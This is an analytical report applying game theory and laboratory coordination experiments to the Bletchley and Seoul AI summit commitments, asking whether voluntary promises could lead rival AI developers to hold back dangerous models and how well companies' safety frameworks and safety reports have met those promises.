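McAdams uses focal points to explain how a law could guide people who do not fear punishment. Suppose a country has no custom about which side of the road to drive on. Its government proclaims that drivers should keep left, but everybody knows it never enforces its proclamations. Drivers would probably keep left anyway, because each would expect the others to and nobody wants a head-on collision. They need not respect the government or think left is better. Schelling made the same point about a sign in a department store that suggests where separated shoppers should meet.

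An official statement has some advantages over a private one, since the press covers it and it may stand out simply because it comes from the state. But it can also get lost among other statements. McAdams imagines people who have to settle on one of three systems of measurement, each of which already has many supporters. In that case, one more endorsement makes no difference unless its source is somehow special.

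The Bletchley Declaration stood out at first because it was, according to Velasco and colleagues, the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. But Brookings found that the G7, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the United Nations and the international standards bodies were also working on AI governance. With so many forums issuing statements, a developer would find it harder to guess which one its rivals were using as their guide.

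McAdams and Nadler tested whether a message without a penalty affects people whose interests conflict. In each round of their game, two students chose separately whether to insist on getting their way or to give way. If one insisted and the other gave way, the one who insisted earned $2 and the other earned nothing. If both gave way, each earned $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1. In some sessions, the experimenters first spun a pointer to pick which student should give way, and told everyone they could ignore it.

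Without any message, students made the choice that the pointer would have recommended 51% of the time. This rose to 65% with the pointer, 74% when a randomly chosen student made the recommendation, and 76% when that student had earned the role by doing well in a quiz. If the two players in a pair decided independently, both would have followed the recommendation in about 58% of pairs in the quiz sessions, compared with 26% making the same choices without a message. The messages influenced even players who were told to give way, but a large share of pairs still failed to reach the recommended outcome.

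McAdams and Nadler also discuss an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter that is closer to the AI case, because all the players preferred the same outcome, as in an assurance game. Bohnet and Cooter added 20 cents to the payoff from the worse choice, along with a 10% chance of a 200-cent "punishment", so the expected value of that choice stayed the same. Significantly more players then made the better choice. The word "punishment" may have pointed players towards the better outcome, but it may also have expressed disapproval of the worse choice. The gamble would also have made the worse choice less attractive to anyone who dislikes risk.

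### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The Reuters report *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) gives the usual count, which matches the list at the end of the declaration. "Sign" is a loose word, because the declaration lists "countries represented". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses the word "agreed". The list includes no companies, although companies are the ones that would have to hold models back.

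By endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they acknowledged that developers might fail to keep AI systems under control. Probably the declaration's largest contribution to common knowledge was to make it harder for anyone in Washington to argue that Beijing saw no danger, or for anyone in Beijing to argue the same about Washington. This agreement did not last in the same form, because China attended the Seoul summit but did not join its declaration. Brookings suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements that it considered too Western.

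In the text published by the UK government, the countries resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and each would develop its own policies, which might differ with national circumstances. They would also support an international research network and keep talking, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They placed responsibility on developers, including for testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times.

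A focal point has to identify a particular action. Schelling's store sign works because it directs lost shoppers to the information booth. A sign that only described getting lost as a serious matter and urged shoppers to cooperate would not show them where to go. Suppose two developers each find that a new model can break into company networks. One withholds the model, and the other releases it with filters and a report on its tests. The Bletchley Declaration contains no limit on what a model may be able to do and no condition for releasing one, so both developers could cite it in their defence, and neither could have used it to predict what the other would do.

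Bletchley did not create a focal point for restraint. Testing was the closest it came to a specific action for companies, and testing is not itself restraint. The more detailed discussion of testing took place the next day in a smaller group, which according to the UK government included ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China.

In the declaration's defence, a text with a firm limit would probably have attracted fewer countries, and perhaps not both the United States and China. A first meeting can also establish where later, more specific proposals should go. Velasco and colleagues argue that each early summit built on the last, citing companies' promise at Seoul to present their risk frameworks in Paris. The summit series itself may have become a focal point, where governments and developers expected one another to bring plans for frontier AI. That would have helped them negotiate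 restraint, but it gave no developer a reason to think that its rivals had already begun to hold back.

### Beliefs about danger and beliefs about rivals

A public statement can change how people behave without changing what they expect of others. University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* reports that McAdams has two theories of how law works apart from its penalties: it helps people coordinate, and it signals new information. Drivers who see a new speed limit on a bend, for instance, may learn how fast others will be going, and they may also learn that the bend is more dangerous than it looks.

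Both effects appear in the earlier assurance game. A company that put the chance of its rival holding back at 60% would hold back too if a summit raised that estimate to 80%.

Alternatively, the summit could leave the estimate at 60% and persuade the company that racing by anyone creates a danger that costs both companies 1. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, but racing alone falls from 3 to 2, mutual racing from 2 to 1 and holding back alone from 0 to −1. The expected payoffs are now

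- restraint: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.0
- racing: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The company holds back, although it trusts its rival no more than before, because it now needs only a 1/2 chance that the rival will hold back too, down from 2/3.

In a prisoner's dilemma, only a change in beliefs about danger can help. If the companies in the earlier example come to believe that racing by either one lowers both their payoffs by 1.5, they are in an assurance game, as they were with a fine of that size. Even then, restraint is the better choice for each company only if its rival is more than 80% likely to hold back. A summit might therefore have to convince developers of the danger before anything they learned there about one another could matter.

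The International AI Safety Report is the summits' main attempt to change beliefs about danger. It grew out of Bletchley, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and in 2026. Brookings compares it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the evidence on global warming for governments. Bengio's panel also assesses evidence without recommending policies, so the report does not pick out an action either.

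A shared report could affect what developers expect of one another. If two companies learn of a danger privately, each becomes more willing to hold back but has no reason to think the other has too. If they learn of it from a report they know both have read, each can infer that the other has also become more willing. That makes restraint less risky for both, even though neither has promised anything.

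The strength of this effect depends on whether developers learn anything from the report. They know more about their own unreleased models than an outside panel does, so governments and investors may learn more from it. Brookings also doubts that a process designed for climate change, which moves more slowly, can keep up with AI. Where the experts disagree, publishing the report also makes their disagreement common knowledge. A developer that finds the evidence alarming may then fear that its rivals will side with the less worried experts.

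### When rivals have unequal leads

Even a clear focal point may fail if it suits one party better than another. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of people choose between X and Y without communicating, and paid them only if their choices matched. When both choices paid both players $5, 76% of people chose X, and the expected rate of matching was 64%. When X paid one player ten cents more than Y did, and Y paid the other player ten cents more than X did, the expected rate fell to 38%, below the 50% that coin flips would give.

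*Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) repeated these games with 142 students in Germany and found a similar drop. The table lists the first player's payoff before the second's.

| Both choose X | Both choose Y | Matching in Crawford and colleagues | Matching in van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 38% | 49% |
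| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 47% | 50% |

The students in the German experiment played in teams of two and had to explain their suggestions to a teammate, and these explanations show why matching broke down. With equal payoffs, most who thought about the other team's choice reasoned from the labels, for instance that X comes first. With unequal payoffs, no more than a tenth did so, and most thought about who would get the larger sum. One student suggested the option that paid their own team more, guessing that the other team would give in because the difference was only four euro cents. If both teams reason this way, they fail to match.

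The size of the drop varied by setting. When players chose among three slices of a pie, one of them a different colour, Crawford and colleagues found that the matching rate fell from 89% with equal payoffs to 31% or less with unequal ones. Van Elten and Penczynski saw it fall only from 44% to about 40%.

*Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) reports an experiment with 288 British students that tested whether people coordinate better when more is at stake. With equal payoffs, tripling the prize from £5 to £15 raised the expected rate of matching from 72% to 96%. With unequal payoffs, the rate stayed at about 50% whether the prize was around 50 pence, £5 or £15. These sums are trivial next to the stakes in AI, but the results don't support the idea that high stakes are enough to make rivals coordinate when their payoffs are unequal.

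Because AI developers are unequal, different forms of restraint favor different companies. Suppose company A is ahead of company B. A freeze at today's capabilities would preserve A's lead, while a common ceiling somewhat above A's level would let B catch up. Say the freeze is worth 5 to A and 4 to B, the ceiling is worth 4 to A and 5 to B, and both get 2 if they cannot agree on one and keep racing. Both would prefer either form of restraint to racing, but each has a reason to hold out for its own, much as in the game with unequal payoffs.

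The laboratory results probably overstate the difficulty, because real companies can talk and bargain for months, which the students could not do with their opponents. McAdams and Nadler also got better results in a game with a sharper conflict of interest, probably because their players received an explicit recommendation, whereas players choosing between X and Y had only alphabetical order to guide them. Rivals with unequal leads would therefore need a summit to name one form of restraint. The governments at Bletchley did not name any, and the Seoul commitments left each company to set its own limits.

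## Promises without penalties: the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments went further than the Bletchley Declaration because 16 companies promised a specific form of restraint. But the text sets no penalty for breaking the promise, so its effect depends on whether rivals have reason to believe it. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" because making them requires no sacrifice and nobody can enforce them.

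### What the companies promised

AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the Seoul commitments. The eight clauses cover risk management (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII).

| Clause | What each company undertakes | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | To assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Whether to test during training, and whether to use outside evaluators |
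| II. Thresholds | To set the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and to check whether a model has reached it | Where that point lies and how to measure it |
| III. Mitigations | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including how it will protect unreleased models from theft | Which safeguards to use |
| IV. Crossing a threshold | To go on only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
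| V. Improvement | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI. Accountability | To adhere to clauses I to V, with assigned roles and sufficient resources | Who is responsible, and what counts as sufficient |
| VII. Transparency | To publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and to share more with trusted bodies in private | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
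| VIII. Outside involvement | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks and its adherence | Whether to involve any |

Clause IV is the only one that commits companies to restraint. It covers development as well as release, so a company would have to stop work on a model it could not make safe enough, even if it never meant to release it. A company could carry out most of the other clauses without limiting the models it develops or releases.

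How much restraint clause IV requires depends on where a company sets its threshold. A company may define the threshold by a model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model will be used. It should explain its choice, give examples of intolerable risk and make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it does not have to choose the same threshold as anyone else. Suppose company A will withhold any model that could help an amateur make a known biological weapon, while company B will withhold only a model that could design a new one. If both build a model that can help amateurs make known weapons but not design new ones, A has to withhold it and B can release it without either breaking its promise.

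A company deciding whether to race therefore needs to know how low its rivals' thresholds are, as well as whether its rivals are honest. In the assurance game from the start of the report, A holds back only if it thinks B is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. If A is certain that B will keep its word, but sees only an even chance that B's threshold is low enough to stop B's next model, it puts the chance that B will hold back at 1/2 and races.

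Governments could have narrowed this gap. On the second day of the summit, according to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. China did not take part. Under clause II, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined, so companies could have adopted a shared limit in their own documents, but the clause has little effect without one.

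Companies can also change their limits. The signatories said their approaches "may evolve" with the science, and agreed to announce any changes and explain them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026. Some freedom to revise is sensible, since nobody in 2024 knew how best to measure these risks. But a rival that relies on a company's limit also has to guess whether the limit will still apply when a model reaches it.

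### Who signed

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists neither the Emirates nor China among the parties to the leaders' declaration.

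Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the number of Chinese signatories to three. DeepSeek, whose new model had just helped send Nvidia's share price plummeting, was not among them. An American developer worried about Chinese competition therefore had no promise from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that worried investors most.

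The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, explaining how they would meet the commitments. The original 16 had about nine months to do this. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### When a rival can believe a promise

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that promises anyone can break without penalty should not all be dismissed, but that talking does not reliably lead people to the best outcome. In their example, a job applicant knows her own ability and an employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the harder job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says.

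The employer could also ignore everything she says, in which case she might as well talk nonsense. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when two people share a language and neither has a reason to mislead the other.

They propose two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A statement is *self-committing* if expecting others to believe it makes the speaker want to carry it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. "I'm off to the Italian place", said to a friend who wants to eat together, passes both tests. The speaker wants to go there if the friend is going, and would not want to send the friend there while eating somewhere else.

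Now suppose that company A promises restraint to company B. With the payoffs from the assurance game, A receives:

| | B believes A and restrains | B doubts A and races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 4 | 0 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 3 | 2 |

If B believes the promise, A gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would get 5 by racing alone, so it would break the promise as soon as B believed it. The same written promise can therefore give a company some reason to trust its rival in the first game but none in the prisoner's dilemma.

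The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise is worthless even in the assurance game, because the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". Suppose A has already decided to race. It still wants B to restrain, since it gets 3 if B restrains and only 2 if B races, so it makes the same promise that an honest company would make. The promise is therefore not self-signalling. B knows that it would hear the same words either way, so they should not change its estimate of what A will do.

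Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the players coordinate a good deal. One reason to think so is that if A expects B to believe it, A has no motive to race, because racing would earn it 3 rather than 4. A would race only if it expected B to doubt it, so both trust and distrust can be self-fulfilling in this game.

Farrell and Rabin also discuss business cartels. Suppose two firms compete over many periods, and one proposes that both cut output to raise prices. Each firm would profit from the other's cut even if it planned to cheat, so the proposal is not self-signalling. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, which would make little sense if such talk never worked.

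Farrell had suggested in earlier work that the order of events matters. Aumann's objection is compelling if a player chooses a move and then speaks, but the outcome is less clear if the player speaks first. The companies at Seoul were probably in both positions. They had not yet decided what to do about models several years away, but a company with a model already in training had made many of its decisions about that model before it signed.

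Partly opposed interests may also help explain why the promises were so vague. A job applicant who wants to seem slightly more capable than she is cannot credibly state her exact ability, because she would inflate any figure. She may still be believed if she can choose only between a few broad labels and the next one up would land her in a job she could not handle. Similarly, a developer that wants to seem slightly more cautious than it is might be believed when it promises to avoid "severe" risks, but not when it gives a precise risk level.

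### Promises in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas by letting people send messages before they play a stag hunt. Stag corresponds to restraint and hare to racing, though players saw only neutral labels.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared three versions of a stag hunt. A player who chose hare earned 800 points whatever the partner did. Two players who both chose stag earned 1,000 each, but a player who chose stag alone earned nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs chose stag together when neither player could send messages, 53% did when one player could announce an intention, and 90% did when both could. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, interprets the messages as reassurance, because each player already preferred the stag outcome and mainly needed to know that the other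 would choose stag too.

But Aumann's objection has little force in this game, because a player who has decided on hare earns 800 whatever the partner chooses and so gains nothing by misleading them. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, therefore ran this game alongside one in which misleading the partner was profitable. In the second game, a player who chose hare earned 900 if the partner chose stag and 700 if the partner also chose hare. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In half of the sessions, both players first completed a sentence beginning "I intend to choose".

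People promised stag about equally often in both games, 86% of the time in Cooper and colleagues' version and 81% in the other. But in the version where lying brought no gain, pairs who had both promised stag both chose it 137 times out of 148, compared with only 32 times out of 130 in the version where lying brought a gain. Messages still raised the share of pairs that reached the better outcome in that version, but only from 5.5% to 18.5%.

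Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got a much more hopeful result. He had 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students, play ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In the main sessions, one player in each pair marked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a slip of paper, the experimenters delivered it, and then both players chose. He used three sets of payoffs, and in all of them a player could gain by lying. One set is the assurance game from the start of this report with every payoff multiplied by 10 and raised by 50.

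With those payoffs, 84% of pairs reached the better outcome when one player sent a message, compared with 21% when nobody did. Across all three sets, the rates were 86% and 16%. Players who promised to choose stag did so 94% of the time, so their partners had good reason to believe them.

| Experiment | Does a player who plans on hare gain by promising stag? | No messages | One player sends a message | Both send messages |
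|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, Cooper's payoffs | No | 2% | not tested | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, changed payoffs | Yes | 5.5% | not tested | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | 16% | 86% | not tested |

*The percentages are the shares of pairs in which both players chose stag.*

To find out why his results were so different from those in Manchester, Charness repeated the game that had gone badly there, with the same payoffs but only one player sending a message, and 84% of his pairs reached the better outcome. The payoffs alone therefore cannot explain the gap. He suggests that messages may be harder to interpret when both players send them at once, that people may trust handwriting more than a computer screen, or that the two groups of students expected different things of one another. Ellingsen and Östling (2009) conclude in *When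 Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that, in theory, two-way messages between inexperienced players help in some games and do harm in others.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. When the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, and everyone knew it, the share of pairs reaching the better outcome fell to 38%. Two of the six groups of players almost always chose stag, two soon settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Under his most conservative statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from those without messages.

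In a prisoner's dilemma, promises were nearly useless. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but kept their promise in only 7. Both players cooperated in 2% of pairs.

Honesty does not guarantee a good outcome either. Clark and colleagues ran another game in which a player who planned to choose hare wanted the partner to choose hare too, so nobody had a reason to lie. People mostly told the truth, but about half of their announcements were for hare, and play settled on the worse outcome. Similarly, a company that honestly announces that it will race can coordinate with its rivals on racing.

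### From students to companies

The Seoul commitments resemble the less encouraging experiments in some ways. All the companies made their promises at once, as in Manchester, and a company that intends to race probably gains when its rivals hold back. Some companies had also settled their plans before they signed. But the Barcelona experiment, which used the same payoffs as this report, had an 84% success rate. The laboratory evidence is therefore consistent with promises mattering a great deal in an assurance game, or hardly at all.

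Real companies also have advantages that experimenters remove. Crawford explains that a typical design keeps players anonymous and changes their partners so that nobody can build a reputation or take revenge. OpenAI and Google know who made which promise, and they will still be competing next year. Charness expects reputation to improve coordination outside the laboratory.

Other differences point the opposite way. The players in these experiments knew the payoffs and usually learned after each round what their partner had done. A developer doesn't know for certain whether its rival is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and may not find out for months that the rival has broken its word. The students' promises covered a single choice a few minutes later, while a company's promise has to hold through new investors, new chief executives and several generations of models.

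Each game also has only two players, and more companies than that signed the Seoul commitments. Suppose each rival keeps its promise 94% of the time, like Charness's senders, and one company racing is enough to ruin restraint for everyone. If rivals decide independently, a company can be 94% sure of restraint with one rival, 69% sure with six, and 40% sure with 15. The assurance game requires 2/3, so its confidence would be just high enough with six rivals and far too low with 15. However, few of the Seoul signatories were close enough to the frontier to count as rivals in this sense.

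The laboratory percentages are therefore a poor guide to what companies will do. The contrast between the games is more useful, because participants in each came from the same university and faced the same kind of message. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, there is little reason to expect that a better ceremony or a more solemn text would have made them keep their promises.

### What a penalty would add

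A penalty for breaking a promise can resolve Aumann's objection. Suppose a company that promises restraint and then races loses 1.5 in fines, customers or reputation. In the assurance game, a company that secretly plans to race would get 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 if it promised restraint and its rival believed it, but 2 if it stayed silent and both companies raced. It would rather stay silent, so a rival that hears a promise can infer that it is sincere. Any penalty above 1 has this effect.

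In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty above 1 would make the promise self-committing, like the fine in the earlier example, but the penalty has to be above 3 before the promise reveals what the company intends. With a penalty of 2, a company that lies still gets 5 − 2 = 3, more than the 2 it would get if both sides raced openly.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises of this kind to the race between careful and careless teams described earlier. A careful team advances one step per round and a careless team one and a half. Before the race starts, each team can offer to commit to safety, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a team breaks it, the other team or an outside institution can slow that team down.

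The teams follow one of five strategies and tend to copy whichever is doing best:

- Work safely if there is a deal and unsafely otherwise, but never punish.
- Do the same, and punish a partner that breaks the deal.
- Work safely without making any deal.
- Make a deal and then work unsafely.
- Refuse any deal and work unsafely.

When the chance of disaster is low, teams that openly refuse the deal come to dominate, which in the model is the better result for the teams as a group. In much of the middle range, where careless teams would otherwise dominate, teams that make deals and punish those who break them dominate instead. When the risk is high, teams work safely even without a deal.

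These results depend on effective punishment. In one version, punishing slows a safe team by 0.3 steps per round and the cheat by a full step. The cheat then advances at 0.5 steps per round and the punisher at 0.7, so cheating no longer wins the race. In another version, punishing slows both sides by a full step. The punisher stops while the cheat still moves at 0.5, and some teams that make deals in order to break them survive. Han and colleagues conclude that participants need an effective way to punish violators. An outside institution can also punish them, though smaller penalties work less well in the middle range.

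Han and colleagues favour voluntary deals over a universal rule because a regulator may not know how dangerous the technology is. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares these deals with penalties for all unsafe work. Both policies make teams more careful at middle levels of risk, but general penalties also lead them to give up low-risk work that would have benefited them as a group. The case for voluntary deals is weaker for the most dangerous models, because a disaster in Han's model of the race destroys only the careless team's own gains, and a team that refuses to commit faces no penalty for endangering others.

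Commitments in this model are also voluntary in a narrower sense than those made at Seoul. A team can refuse the deal, but once it accepts, it is penalized for breaking it. The Seoul signatories were free to refuse too, but the text sets no penalty for breaking their word. Nor did they make their promises conditional on one another's, as the model does by having a deal take effect only when both teams accept it. Violations are obvious in the model because a team is either working safely or not. At Seoul, each company wrote the standard for its own conduct, and clause VII may let it withhold some of the evidence.

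Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a violator's public reputation could serve as punishment. A company that broke its Seoul promise might lose customers, staff or the goodwill of regulators. The promise may therefore carry some penalty, but only if somebody notices the breach. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the commitments as about the best one could hope for short of a common policy, but complained that hardly anyone looked at what existing company policies contained or whether the companies were following them.

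Governments could have added a penalty by law. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether the voluntary ones were enough. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

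## What the companies did after Seoul

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, so anyone could check whether a company had published one by then. It is harder to tell whether a framework contains a limit that outsiders could test, and harder still to tell whether the company has ever held back a model because of it, which is the only one of these steps that counts as restraint. The summits changed conduct by changing expectations only if some company held back a model because it thought its rivals would too.

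### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a United Nations report that cites the same scorecard, lists six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

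Of the 20 companies that had signed by December 2025, METR lists no framework for eight: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Six of the eight had signed at Seoul, so by that December they were ten months late.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework from two of the Seoul signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute (2025) had credited Zhipu with a published framework that it was still putting into practice. That record relied partly on companies' own survey answers, which may explain the conflict.

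### Limits that outsiders can test

To carry out clause IV of the Seoul commitments, the promise of restraint, a framework needs a threshold at which a model's abilities become dangerous, along with conditions for halting both deployment and development. METR checked the 12 frameworks for these elements:

| Signatories | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
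|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Six of the 20 signatories therefore had a framework with all three elements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul, while G42, Meta and Microsoft introduced theirs afterwards.

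Even this count overstates the companies' commitments, because a framework can contain an element without committing the company to much. The xAI framework that METR counted describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are mostly not the catastrophic harms that the summits were about.

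Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a model's development or deployment. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon reaches the "High" level, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards are also required during development. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and it holds the model back only if it finds they are not.

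Companies also measure danger from different starting points. OpenAI compares the help a novice would get from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which seems to mean compared with whatever else is available. If a rival releases a dangerous model, OpenAI's threshold stays the same, but Meta could argue that its own next model adds nothing unique. Predicting what Meta will hold back would therefore require predicting what other developers will release.

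*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would get 54%, so most companies could do much better by copying. Such a company would get only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

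Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks against the standards of nuclear power may be natural for a young industry. They also graded what companies wrote rather than what they did. But whatever the right standard is, it matters here that they found the commitments vague enough that outsiders struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would make the final decision. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer in an assurance game needs to think its rival is more than 2/3 likely to hold back before it does the same, and a statement that the rival "may consider" a pause is unlikely to make it that confident.

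Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests that the parties tell one another in advance what they would do if a given danger appeared and how they would decide. The proposal is mainly meant to help them respond together once prevention has failed, but it would also give rivals a better basis for predicting one another's restraint than most of the frameworks do.

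### Missing safety reports

Most of the public accusations against signatories concern transparency. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model yet, without publishing a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed three promises that Google had apparently broken, made at the White House in July 2023, to the G7 that October and at Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when asked whether the British or American safety institute had evaluated the model, though it had given earlier versions of Gemini to the British institute.

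The dispute lasted for months. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The activist group PauseAI published the letter.

Google can reasonably defend its timing, because the Seoul commitments call for public transparency but set no date for reports on individual models. The White House pledge was more specific about content, calling for a report on every major release more powerful than the state of the art. Google's silence about the institutes is harder to defend, because at Seoul it agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models. Nolan and Kahn count its failure to answer as another possible breach.

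xAI went further in July 2025 by releasing Grok 4 without any such report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, got no reply when she asked the company whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped safety testing. He wrote that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether proper tests would have shown a need for more safeguards. A competitor deciding how far to trust xAI would have had the same question and no way to answer it.

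Disputes over companies' own frameworks have continued. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a Google spokesperson, asked whether the company had published any, replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The increase in the score looks material, but the risks Google tests for may not have risen with it. No independent body exists to settle such disagreements before a release.

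Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep even these basic promises must be releasing models too quickly in a rush to dominate the field. His reading is plausible. OpenAI also released its Deep Research tool weeks before the accompanying safety report. But a late report doesn't show that the tests were late or that the company should have delayed the release. None of these accusations shows that a company released a model above its own threshold.

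The delays could still weaken restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a breach becomes more profitable the longer it takes rivals to notice. Safety reports are one of the few ways a rival can check whether a company tested an AI model properly, so a breach is harder to notice when the report arrives weeks after the release or never.

### Models that companies held back

The best-known case of a company withholding a finished model is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, Anthropic instead gave a few operators of critical infrastructure access to the model and set aside $100 million to help them secure their systems. No regulator had the power to demand this, so legal compulsion does not explain the decision.

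Seoul probably doesn't explain Anthropic's decision to withhold the model either. Anthropic had adopted its framework before that summit, and it had reasons to hold the model back whatever its rivals did. The programme was meant to put defenders ahead of attackers, which suggests Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread and was not counting on other developers to wait. The restraint was also temporary. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the company released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June.

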